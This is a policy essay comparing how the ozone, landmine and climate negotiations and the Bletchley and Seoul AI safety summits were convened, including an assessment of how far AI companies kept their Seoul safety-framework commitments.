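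The chemical producers also had possible replacements for CFCs. Scientists in Geneva listed three that would do little or no harm to ozone, but no company had yet produced them in commercial quantities. While CFCs stayed legal and cheap, a company had little reason to invest in replacements. Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, wanted a firm schedule for this reason, according to Negroponte, though other parts of the administration resisted. The prospect of a new market also caused a dispute, because Japan feared that a few countries would monopolise the technology. Manufacturers sat in on the detailed talks in London. This doesn't prove that they supported deeper cuts, but by then they were discussing how to replace CFCs.

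The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* counts 184 ratifications by 2003. Ratification became universal in 2009, when Timor-Leste joined.

### Canada's invitation to sign a ban

Landmine negotiators began in a forum with a wide membership and a consensus rule, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty restricts weapons such as mines and booby-traps, and its members spent more than two years revising the rules on mines. On 3 May 1996 they agreed on tighter restrictions but no ban, although more than 40 states already wanted one. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, blame the consensus rule. Both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which favoured a ban.

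Canada responded by inviting states that supported a ban to Ottawa that October. Fifty took part and 24 observed. In his closing speech, Axworthy surprised the delegates by calling on all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a worldwide ban, and many people thought the revised restrictions were the most that states would accept. The UN secretary-general, the president of the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, backed him at once. Austria wrote the drafts and hosted the first meeting to discuss them, and Germany, Belgium and Norway hosted the later ones.

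The organisers then made support for the goal a condition of voting. In June 1997, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration naming a comprehensive ban as an essential element of the treaty. Only governments that had supported this declaration could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo in September, but others could attend as observers. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counted 90 full participants and 32 observers. Russia, China and India, all central to the earlier consensus talks, were not full participants.

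The voting rule also protected the draft. Without consensus, a change needed the support of two-thirds of the participants, or 60 votes out of 90, so any 31 governments could block it. African states, many of them badly affected by mines, made up about a third of the participants. Nobody called a vote. The chair, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, judged where most delegations stood and moved on. ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997) records that the conference adopted these rules by consensus, so the United States, a full participant, had not blocked the procedure under which it later lost.

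The United States had not decided to take part until August. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea, to keep an anti-tank system that included anti-personnel mines, and to be able to leave the treaty if attacked. It later dropped its request for an explicit Korean exception and asked instead for a nine-year delay in applying certain provisions, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. The other delegations gave the Americans 24 more hours and then refused their requests. Peace Magazine reports that when the talks resumed on 17 September, delegates adopted the treaty in less than half an hour. Axworthy said the supporters of a ban "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

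The refusal to weaken the text for the United States probably did not keep China or Russia out. Delegates told Velin that neither country would sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future. One senior source disagreed and said that the treaty's definition and verification rules cut off Russia, China and India. The delegates' view has better evidence behind it, because those governments had just refused a ban in talks where they could block anything they disliked. It is less certain whether the refusal kept the United States out. Delegates discussed a general transition period, but Maslen and Herby write that Washington did not think the version on offer was enough for it to join early.

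In December 1997, 121 governments signed the landmine ban in Ottawa, about two and a half times as many as had supported a ban fourteen months earlier. The ICRC also wanted a ban, but it took no side in any war and, unlike the campaign, did not publicly attack particular governments. Maslen and Herby write that its special status as an international organisation and its network of professional military officers gave it access to governments and armed forces that campaigners often lacked. They are judging their own employer, but the example fits the distinction between taking a position on an outcome and taking sides between participants.

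### The withdrawals since 2025

No state left the landmine treaty for a quarter of a century. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2025). All five border Russia and cited the threat to their security. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

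The treaty's exit rule allowed this. A withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is at war at that point, when the war ends. Ukraine could not leave while fighting Russia, so in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty, and it has since produced and used mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) describes the suspension as unlawful. Some delegations in 1997 had wanted no right of withdrawal, but Ukraine's conduct suggests that a stricter clause would not have stopped a government that believed it needed mines to survive.

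The treaty still has 162 members. Lebanon joined in May 2026 during an armed conflict, which Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) offers as proof of the treaty's continuing value. The casualty figures do not show that the ban has failed among its members. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* places 1,891 of these casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, about half the total, and neither country belongs to the treaty.

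The withdrawals show that members' restraint depended partly on what a powerful non-member did. Canada's self-selected conference left Russia free to use mines, and when Russia laid them on a large scale, five of its neighbours no longer wanted to be bound by the treaty. A softer treaty might not have prevented this, since Russia might have refused that too. Self-selection at Oslo also predicted only imperfectly which states would stay. Of the states that withdrew, Finland and Estonia had come only as observers, and Finland had asked for more time to destroy stockpiles, but Poland had been a full participant.

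### Why the two treaties parted

Tolba opened by asking for an end to CFCs, kept the reluctant producers in the talks and settled for a cut of half. The agreement included regular scientific reviews and let the parties vote for deeper cuts. Canada made support for its goal, a total ban on landmines, a condition of joining the talks. It got the ban at once, but the treaty had no partial obligation that the United States or Russia could accept first and strengthen later.

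Yet Tolba's patience would probably not have worked for landmines. A country that refused the ozone protocol lost customers and suppliers, whereas the largest holders of mines could make their own. Refrigerator makers could switch to another chemical, but a general who counted on mines to slow an invasion had no equally cheap replacement and would worry about the army across the border if he gave them up.

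An incomplete treaty can also achieve more against landmines than against ozone depletion. A mine that Mozambique does not lay will not injure anyone there, whatever the United States does. CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere, so one large producer outside the protocol could undo the cuts made by many small ones. The European Community warned in Geneva that stricter limits would be pointless if significant producers then refused to sign. Canada could therefore proceed without the largest holders of mines, but Tolba needed the largest CFC producers to join.

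### What could carry over to frontier AI

Frontier AI, like ozone, has few actors that matter. Tolba needed about nine delegations to settle the main figures, and a convener of AI talks could gather the governments of the leading developers in an even smaller group. The convener would have to bring other countries in earlier than Tolba did, or they would repeat Ghana's complaint.

A trade penalty is possible, but its force depends on who imposes it. A group that included the United States could deny advanced chips to countries outside an agreement. A group without it would have to rely on its buying power, for example by refusing to buy models that had not passed an independent test. If enough large markets did so, a developer would lose sales by staying out, as a refrigerator exporter would have under the ozone treaty. Enforcement would be harder than for refrigerators, which customs officers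 can test, because a model can reach users over a network. A developer can also use a powerful model inside the company without selling it, so restricting market access could support rules on release better than limits on training or internal use.

Frontier AI has no equivalent yet of the substitute chemicals. Safety tests and slower releases delay a developer, and a company in the lead has no replacement product that would earn the same money with less risk. Governments could create part of the missing incentive by buying only tested models. They could also offer poorer countries delayed obligations and money for computing power, much as the ozone negotiators offered them more time and help with substitutes.

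The Würzburg meeting is easier to copy. A convener could ask several independent institutes to run the same tests on the same frontier models and publish how far their results agree. Developers would have to grant access, and given Japan's complaint, the convener should probably invite the sceptics too. The comparison would be useful even to a convener that had not chosen a goal, and it would give reluctant governments one less reason to delay.

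Canada's route looks less promising for limits on the most capable models. States without leading developers could sign a strict ban among themselves and restrict what their own armies and agencies use, but the ban would not cover the companies building the models. If governments come to see frontier AI as a military necessity, they may also abandon their promises once a rival outside the agreement frightens them, as Russia's neighbours did.

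## The climate conferences in Copenhagen and Paris, and how the chair handled the text

The countries that have joined the 1992 UN climate convention (its "parties") meet every year in a Conference of the Parties (COP). The government that chairs the meeting, called the presidency, is usually the host. Denmark chaired the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, and France chaired the Paris conference in December 2015. Both wanted an ambitious global agreement. As European Union members, they already had strict climate rules, so they stood to gain if other countries accepted similar duties.

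Both conferences also worked by consensus, because the parties had never agreed on a voting rule. On the first day in Copenhagen, Papua New Guinea proposed deciding by a two-thirds majority, but the proposal did not win consensus. Nearly every government attended both conferences, so attendance cannot explain why Copenhagen failed and Paris succeeded.

### The Danish text

Brazil was due to chair the Copenhagen conference under the UN's regional rotation. According to *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020), Denmark's lead negotiator, Thomas Becker, persuaded Brazil and other developing countries to accept Denmark instead. In return, he promised them a process that would not favour rich countries and a legally binding treaty with strong financial help for poorer ones.

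By October 2009 the official text was 200 pages long, with about 2,000 bracketed options marking wording that the parties had not settled. The climate minister, Connie Hedegaard, wanted to keep working through it with all the parties. Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen's office had lost patience and was secretly testing a Danish compromise with a few rich countries and their allies. Becker resigned that month. Soon afterwards Rasmussen signalled that the agreement would be only "politically" binding, which broke the promise to Brazil.

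A week before the conference, the Danes discussed their draft at a secret meeting of 20 to 30 countries. The United States, China and Russia asked for copies in advance, and the Danes sent them out even though Hedegaard feared a leak. On the second day of the conference, someone leaked a version to *The Guardian*. The newspaper's report, republished by Common Dreams (2009), said the draft would give rich countries more power, sideline the UN in future climate talks, and let rich countries emit nearly twice as much per person in 2050 as poorer ones.

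The UN's climate chief, Yvo de Boer, called the 13-page draft an informal paper circulated as a "basis for discussion" (Miller, 2009, *Tempers Rise over Danish Text at Climate Summit*). Even if he was right, most parties had taken no part in that discussion.

The leak damaged Denmark's later proposals. On 16 December Rasmussen replaced Hedegaard as chair, and the presidency announced it would put forward two texts based largely on the parties' own drafts. Many countries objected before they had seen them. The *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, records that a plenary due at 1 pm opened at 10 pm. The vice-president chairing it explained that Rasmussen was "consulting on how to conduct consultations". Bangladesh, Tuvalu, Egypt and Guatemala said he had not yet contacted them.

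An experienced negotiator told Walker and Biedenkopf that the rejected proposal was balanced and realistic, but "nobody trusted the Danes anymore". A member of the Danish presidency thought the parties would probably have accepted it. A Danish official has an obvious reason to think so, but what happened to the next text suggests that the proposal's content was not the main obstacle.

About 28 leaders tried to write an agreement line by line, and President Obama finally settled the terms of the Copenhagen Accord with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Reporters had the details before the closing plenary began. Most negotiating groups wanted to adopt the accord, but Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela refused. Most of the criticism concerned how the leaders had made the deal.

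Monheim (2015) reports in *The management of multilateral negotiations* that Rasmussen called for a vote, although the parties had no voting rule, and told the delegates that he did not know "your rules". After nearly 13 hours, the conference decided only to "take note" of the Accord, which meant acknowledging it without adopting it. More than 140 countries nevertheless indicated support for it during 2010. Most of them had not helped write it, so many governments could evidently accept its terms.

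### What France did differently

France studied Denmark's mistakes. It put officials from the foreign and environment ministries into one team under Laurence Tubiana, a veteran of climate talks, and the foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, presided. Its methods, in the order it used them, were these:

1. **A year of consultations.** Fabius made on average one round-the-world trip a month. Four roving ambassadors, whom France chose for their knowledge of people and regions rather than of climate change, built up contacts with delegations. Tørstad (2026), in *How France Delivered COP21*, adds that the French also held short meetings with every delegation at the conference itself. One Dutch negotiator recalled that they said little and listened.
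2. **A promise of "no surprises".** After Copenhagen, delegates could take this to mean that France had no hidden text. Mexico, which chaired the 2010 conference in Cancún, had been blunter and kept repeating that there was "no Mexican text".
3. **Shared responsibility for the talks.** In informal meetings France paired a co-chair from a developed country with one from a developing country, and in the second week ministers led many of the discussions. It also gave work to delegates with a reputation for being difficult. Claudia Salerno of Venezuela had banged her nameplate in Copenhagen until her hand bled, because Rasmussen would not let her speak. In Paris she led the talks on the treaty's preamble.
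4. **A choice between texts.** At the end of the first week the parties could continue from a compilation of their own proposals or from a version that included compromise wording by the facilitators. They chose the compromise version, with a note of their concerns alongside it, and then handed the drafting to the presidency.
5. **Small groups that others could join.** France borrowed the *indaba*, a format that South Africa had used when it chaired in 2011. On 9 December these sessions began at midnight, with overflow rooms for anyone who wanted to follow. If two sides could not agree, they left to look for a solution and reported back within 30 to 45 minutes.
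6. **Closed doors at the end.** Fabius asked the parties to let him conduct the last two days of talks in private, and they agreed.

Walker and Biedenkopf's interviewees overwhelmingly described the French process as transparent, even though France also asked for private meetings. Joanna Depledge's research on how climate negotiations are organised helps explain why. As Walker and Biedenkopf summarise it, small private meetings let delegations explore solutions at less risk, but delegations differ greatly in capacity, and the parties insist on transparency so that the weaker ones can take part fairly. France held open meetings first and asked for privacy after the parties had seen how it behaved. Denmark began in private, and when it later asked for a closed group to break the deadlock, the parties refused.

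France presented the final draft at 11:51 am on Saturday 12 December as a take-it-or-leave-it text. Delegates had already applauded for ten minutes without knowing exactly what it contained. Then the US secretary of state, John Kerry, telephoned Fabius about the clause on developed countries taking the lead in cutting emissions. An earlier version had used "should", but the final draft used "shall", which would have made the duty legally binding and required the approval of a hostile US Senate.

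The French blamed an overworked secretariat for the change. Developing countries at first refused to restore the softer word, and the Chinese delegation helped mediate. When the plenary resumed, delegates accepted the softer word as the correction of a typing error.

Nicaragua had also threatened to block the agreement. Fabius worked with allies, including the South African chair of the main group of developing countries, to persuade Nicaragua to hold its objections until after adoption. At 7:29 pm the conference adopted the Paris Agreement by consensus on behalf of all the convention's parties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Paris Climate Change Conference* (2015) counts 196 parties. Walker and Biedenkopf count 195, probably because they leave out the European Union, which is a party alongside its member states.

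### How much of the difference was the chair's doing?

Monheim compared Copenhagen with Cancún, where the parties adopted an agreement a year later. He argues that the main countries' interests and the balance of power between them hardly changed in that year, but the management of the talks changed a great deal. In his 55 interviews with negotiators, officials and observers, everyone said the Danish process lacked transparency, and 97% called it exclusive. For Cancún, 76% called the process transparent and 87% called it inclusive.

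Delegates may have judged the chair at Copenhagen more harshly because they knew the conference had failed. But hindsight can't explain all the criticism, since the recorded complaints about secrecy date from before the Accord existed.

A bigger difficulty is that Cancún came after Copenhagen. Monheim acknowledges that negotiators there could build on the Accord, and that many feared the UN process would end if they failed again. He finds the same contrast between badly and well managed talks on trade (Seattle in 1999, Doha in 2001) and on biosafety (Cartagena in 1999, Montreal in 2000). The failure came first in all three pairs, so the comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of better management from the advantage of a second attempt. A well-run conference that succeeded, followed by a badly run one that failed over similar terms, would be stronger evidence.

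Paris had further advantages. In November 2014 the United States and China, the two largest emitters, issued a joint declaration on climate change. The price of renewable energy had fallen steeply. Under the treaty's new design, each country set its own target instead of negotiating over targets for everyone. In *Conference Diplomacy*, an insider's account, the Norwegian official Brun (2016) argues that this looser approach made agreement easier, though he also credits the French presidency. In *Making the Paris Agreement*, Allan, Roger and colleagues also point to several causes and emphasise the treaty's design.

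These advantages probably mattered more than any meeting format. If the United States or China had opposed the agreement in 2015, *indabas* would not have produced a consensus. But the support of the major powers is not enough. In Copenhagen, they all backed the Accord, which already listed actions that countries had pledged for themselves, and five governments still prevented its adoption. In 2009, however, the major powers agreed only on the last day. The Americans and Chinese announced their understanding in 2014, a year before Paris, which gave other governments time to respond.

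The chair's influence is easier to see in the wording of the Paris Agreement. Walker and Biedenkopf's interviewees said that France chose the more ambitious of two options whenever it could, even though a weaker text would also have passed. The agreement requires every country to set a stronger target every five years and to report progress under common rules. It also aims to limit warming to 1.5°C if possible, which was more than most people expected.

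It is harder to credit the chair with what governments did next. IDDRI, a French research institute that Tubiana founded, estimates that projected warming by 2100 has fallen from 4°C to between 2.1°C and 2.8°C. Cheaper renewable energy accounts for some of that fall and might have spread without the treaty. In 2024 the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for the first time, according to ENSURED's *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (2025).

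### A fair process with a goal

Denmark and France wanted similar results, so wanting a result cannot be why Denmark lost the parties' trust. Fabius told the opening session in Paris that he would seek an ambitious agreement, and President Hollande named the temperature limits by which he would judge it. The conferences suggest that a chair can favor an outcome if it keeps the process neutral. Walker and Biedenkopf reach the related conclusion that a mediator may be able to use leverage on a few parties, but a chair facing 195 parties, each with a veto, has to appear impartial to all of them.

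But France did not treat everyone equally in the last hours. The United States obtained a change after the text had closed, while Nicaragua had to wait until its objection could no longer block the agreement. Mexico went further as chair in Cancún, declaring a consensus over Bolivia's explicit objection. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) notes that presiding officers have little guidance on when to declare a consensus. Both chairs had built enough goodwill for the other delegations to accept these decisions. The evidence therefore supports the weaker rule that a chair with a goal needs a process that participants regard as fair, and can then depart from equal treatment in limited ways.

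France was also less open about its drafting than about its general aim. Tørstad describes a text built from the bottom up, in which countries could recognise their own phrases, while Walker and Biedenkopf describe a presidency that chose among those phrases to make the text more ambitious. Both descriptions can be true, and together they are close to what Tallberg's theory of the chair predicts. The parties seem to have tolerated this approach because France respected the limits each had set.

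A chair's commercial interest is harder to allow for than a declared goal. The United Arab Emirates appointed Sultan Al Jaber, the chief executive of Abu Dhabi's national oil company, to chair COP28, the 2023 conference in Dubai. Campaigners and more than a hundred American and European legislators called for his removal. His defenders replied that he had also led a renewable-energy company and could bring oil producers along. Shortly before the conference, journalists published leaked briefing notes for his meetings with foreign governments, which included points about the oil company's business. He denied using them. The conference called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems, which no earlier COP had done, but it did not agree to phase them out. This result doesn't settle the dispute, because another chair might have obtained stronger wording or lost the oil producers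 altogether. The problem extended beyond Dubai. IÉSEG's *Petro-states and climate negotiations* (2024) points out that oil-producing states chaired three conferences in a row.

A convener of AI talks could copy France's order of work, with open consultation first and private drafting last, but few besides France, which later hosted AI meetings itself, have a comparable diplomatic network. Conveners also have less reason to copy this approach when a declaration needs only signatures, because a few governments cannot block it the way five blocked the Copenhagen Accord. A host that cares mainly about the United States and China may therefore be tempted to settle the text with them first.

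## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, called to discuss the safety of frontier AI

In August 2023 the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. It chose a single topic, the risks of frontier AI, and proposed no treaty, ban or regulator. The government's *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023) said the talks would "build consensus on rapid, international action". The aims in its *AI Safety Summit 2023* were just as open: participants would consider the risks and discuss how coordinated action could reduce them.

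This is closest to naming a topic, one of the four degrees of position-taking. The words "rapid, international action" added a mild principle, since a government that accepted the invitation could hardly argue that each country should deal with the risks alone. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government told its guests only what they would discuss, and left open whether the action should consist of laws, voluntary promises or research. Canada had gone further in 1996, when it told governments exactly what it wanted them to sign.

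### A short guest list and a dispute over China

Britain alone decided whom to invite. It asked 27 other countries and the European Union to send ministers to the first day, 1 November, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). On the smaller second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed safety testing with ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). Governments that wanted to test the models had to deal with these companies, because nobody else could give them access.

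The invitation to China caused the most trouble. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech" (VOA, *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*). Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's party, wrote to him that the invitation left her "deeply disturbed" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, arguing that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything it agreed at such a summit.

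Britain compromised by inviting China to only parts of the summit. Chinese officials came on both days, but according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, they were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks. China is also not listed among the governments in the second day's statement on testing. This was a clear departure from process neutrality. The compromise kept China in the general discussion while Britain's allies talked to the developers about testing, but it also meant that the most practical work began without the second-largest AI power.

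China signed the summit's main text, which supports Cleverly's view that it was worth inviting. Truss's prediction is harder to judge, because the text contained almost nothing a government could break.

### What the Bletchley Declaration committed governments to

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if someone misused them or developers lost control of them. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and states that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

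The governments then agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop policies to deal with them, "collaborating as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches might differ. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024, which was the only commitment with a date. No government promised to pass a law, limit a model or pay for anything.

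Getting the United States and China to describe the danger in the same words was still an achievement, and a more specific text might have lost one of them. But other factors also made agreement easier. American companies had given the White House voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, so the US government was moving in the same direction before the summit. Britain also chose the guests and asked very little of them. The signatures therefore can't show how much Britain's open stance contributed.

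### The promises made in Seoul

South Korea and Britain jointly organised the next summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. They kept frontier safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity, which here meant sharing the benefits of AI more widely. The summit was more ambitious than Bletchley because the hosts asked developers to make promises of their own.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more had joined by February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to do the following:

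1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models come to them.
3. Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so.
5. Publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and give public reasons for later changes.

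The fourth promise is less strict than it sounds, because each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Home governments would have a say only "as appropriate". A company could also withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. Even so, the promises were more specific than anything governments had accepted at Bletchley, and most of them came with a deadline.

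The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, while ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The table compares the signatories.

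| Text | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement | Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU |
| The Bletchley Declaration but not the ministerial statement | Brazil, China and Ireland |
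| The ministerial statement without having been at Bletchley | Mexico and New Zealand |
| The second-day statement at Bletchley and the Seoul Declaration | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU |

Ireland's absence matters less than the other two, since the EU signed. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that China took part in person and joined the ministers' discussion on safety, but gives no reason why China did not sign. China may have objected to the more specific text, in which ministers recognised, for example, that governments should promote credible outside evaluation of frontier models built in their countries. But the United States signed, and even more of these models are built there. China may equally have disliked endorsing the work of safety institutes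 that were about to form a network without it.

One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the developers' commitments anyway, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. Because the hosts asked companies and governments to sign separately, they could get a promise from a Chinese developer without one from the Chinese government.

### How far the companies have kept their promises

At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This is a poor early result by the standard of trust used for the other cases.

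The Seoul promises are easier to track because they required companies to publish a document. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a civil society group's check of the original 16 companies after the February 2025 deadline, which found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Twelve of the 20 eventual signatories have since published a safety framework. The table follows *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models.

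| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A frontier safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document that does not cover severe frontier risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The last row includes all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, so the failure to publish was not limited to Chinese companies. Not all twelve frameworks resulted from the summit, since OpenAI had adopted its own in 2023.

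The published frameworks are also vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

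Aviation has had decades to develop its standards, so low scores against them don't prove bad faith. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. It is more telling that all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they had specifically agreed at Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several also judged risk relative to their competitors, which would allow all of them to lower their standards together.

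In the newest assessment, *Silent Revision*, Zhu (September 2026) compared successive versions of the companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment, to see whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn what had changed. Suppose a company starts testing its models every six months instead of every three, and its account mentions only "updated testing commitments". Readers learn where to look but not that the promise has become weaker. Zhu's strict measure counts this change as undisclosed, while the lenient one does not.

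Companies failed to disclose 64% of the changes that mattered on the strict measure, and 30% on the lenient one. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70% of these undisclosed, compared with 52% of the improvements.

These figures need some caution. Zhu worked alone and used a Claude model for the first round of coding, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Other model runs checked the coding, but no second person did. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another, which raises the share of weakenings. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on these judgments. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to give reasons. Anthropic, by contrast, has published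 a marked-up copy with every revision of its main policy since version 2.2, so readers can see each change.

Publishing the changes gives outsiders no say in them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that Anthropic consulted no government or affected group before making a revision that outside observers considered a significant weakening. It argues that when one company lowers its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. A promise that each signatory can rewrite gives the others little assurance, and that assurance was the main reason to ask competitors to sign together.

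Part of the Seoul promise has since become a legal duty. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within 30 days. It can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Neither law requires a company to list every change, according to Zhu. Velasco and colleagues say the summit commitments gave the European code something to build on. This suggests that a voluntary text can matter even if many signatories neglect it, provided a legislature later takes it up.

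### The safety report and the network of institutes

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment of the risks, led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared just before the Seoul summit. About 75 experts oversaw the project, and 30 countries, the UN and the EU supported it. One of its writers works at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), cites more than 1,100 sources, including the assessment that gave the companies' frameworks a median score of 18%.

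The report gives governments a common account of the evidence before they argue about policy, as the ozone modelling at Würzburg did in 1987, but it depends much more on what developers choose to publish. It has nevertheless outlasted the agenda for which Britain commissioned it, and continues alongside the newer UN scientific panel.

The second lasting product was an international network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and study their risks. Britain and the United States set up theirs around the time of the first summit. In Seoul, the ten leaders and the EU declared their "shared ambition to develop an international network" among such bodies, as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows. By January 2025 the members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea,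 the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU's AI Office. Kenya had not signed in Seoul, and Germany and Italy, which had, were not members.

The members first called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later took the name that Finlay uses, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a capability and omits the word "safety", so it may suit governments that want good tests but don't want to commit to a safety agenda. That would fit the argument that measurement can keep participants together when they disagree about regulation, but the name alone is little evidence of how closely the institutes work together.

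China's absence from the network remains a problem. Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China and other non-members might feel excluded and take less interest. The network's technical work could then undermine the broad participation that Britain defended when it invited China.

### What made the format work

Velasco and colleagues give three reasons for the early results. The summits covered the most capable models, which no other forum treated as its main subject. They were frequent enough for one meeting to set a task for the next, as when companies in Seoul promised to publish frameworks before the French summit. National leaders also attended, which gave governments and companies a reason to act. According to the memo, the attention also strengthened the position of safety teams inside the companies.

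The two-day structure also contributed, because a larger group of ministers could sign a general text while a smaller group of leaders worked with developers on testing. The memo recommends making this division permanent. A core group of about 16 members, including China and the United States, would handle advanced AI, and many more countries would discuss its benefits for the public. Leading developers would join the core group, perhaps only as observers. Three successive hosts would plan together, since each host so far had set the agenda according to its own national priorities.

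The memo's 30 authors know the summits well, but not all of them are independent. Henry de Zoete led Britain's work on Bletchley and co-led its negotiations for Seoul, and two others work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company signed the commitments. The memo dates from January 2025, before the deadline for the companies' frameworks, so its claim that the summits drove action is better supported for signatures and new institutions than for what companies did later.

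### Objections to the two summits

Critics complained that civil society was underrepresented at Bletchley. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) described the guests as world leaders, technology executives and "a select group of civil society". The second day's statement on testing lists ten developers alongside the governments. Organisers can reply that small groups reach decisions more easily, and Velasco and colleagues agree, though they add that a narrow guest list reduces a summit's legitimacy. That would explain why Britain limited the numbers, but not why it gave so many places to companies whose conduct was under discussion. Independent groups might have pressed for measurable thresholds or an outside check on the promises, the areas where the Seoul commitments later proved weakest.

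Others objected that a summit on future catastrophes would set aside the harm AI was already doing. The declaration partly meets this objection. Its signatories acknowledged problems of fairness, bias, privacy and manipulated content, and agreed that these needed to be addressed. But they mostly left them to existing organisations and reserved their own list of tasks for frontier risks. Velasco and colleagues defend this division of labour because the OECD, the G7 and the UN already deal with the broader issues. They fear that adding subjects such as social media would draw the summits into too many disputes. The defence is reasonable as long as the other bodies make progress. Talks on biological weapons do not help someone turned down for a job by biased software, but a summit with a crowded agenda might not help them either. Seoul widened the agenda slightly, and later hosts widened it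 much further.

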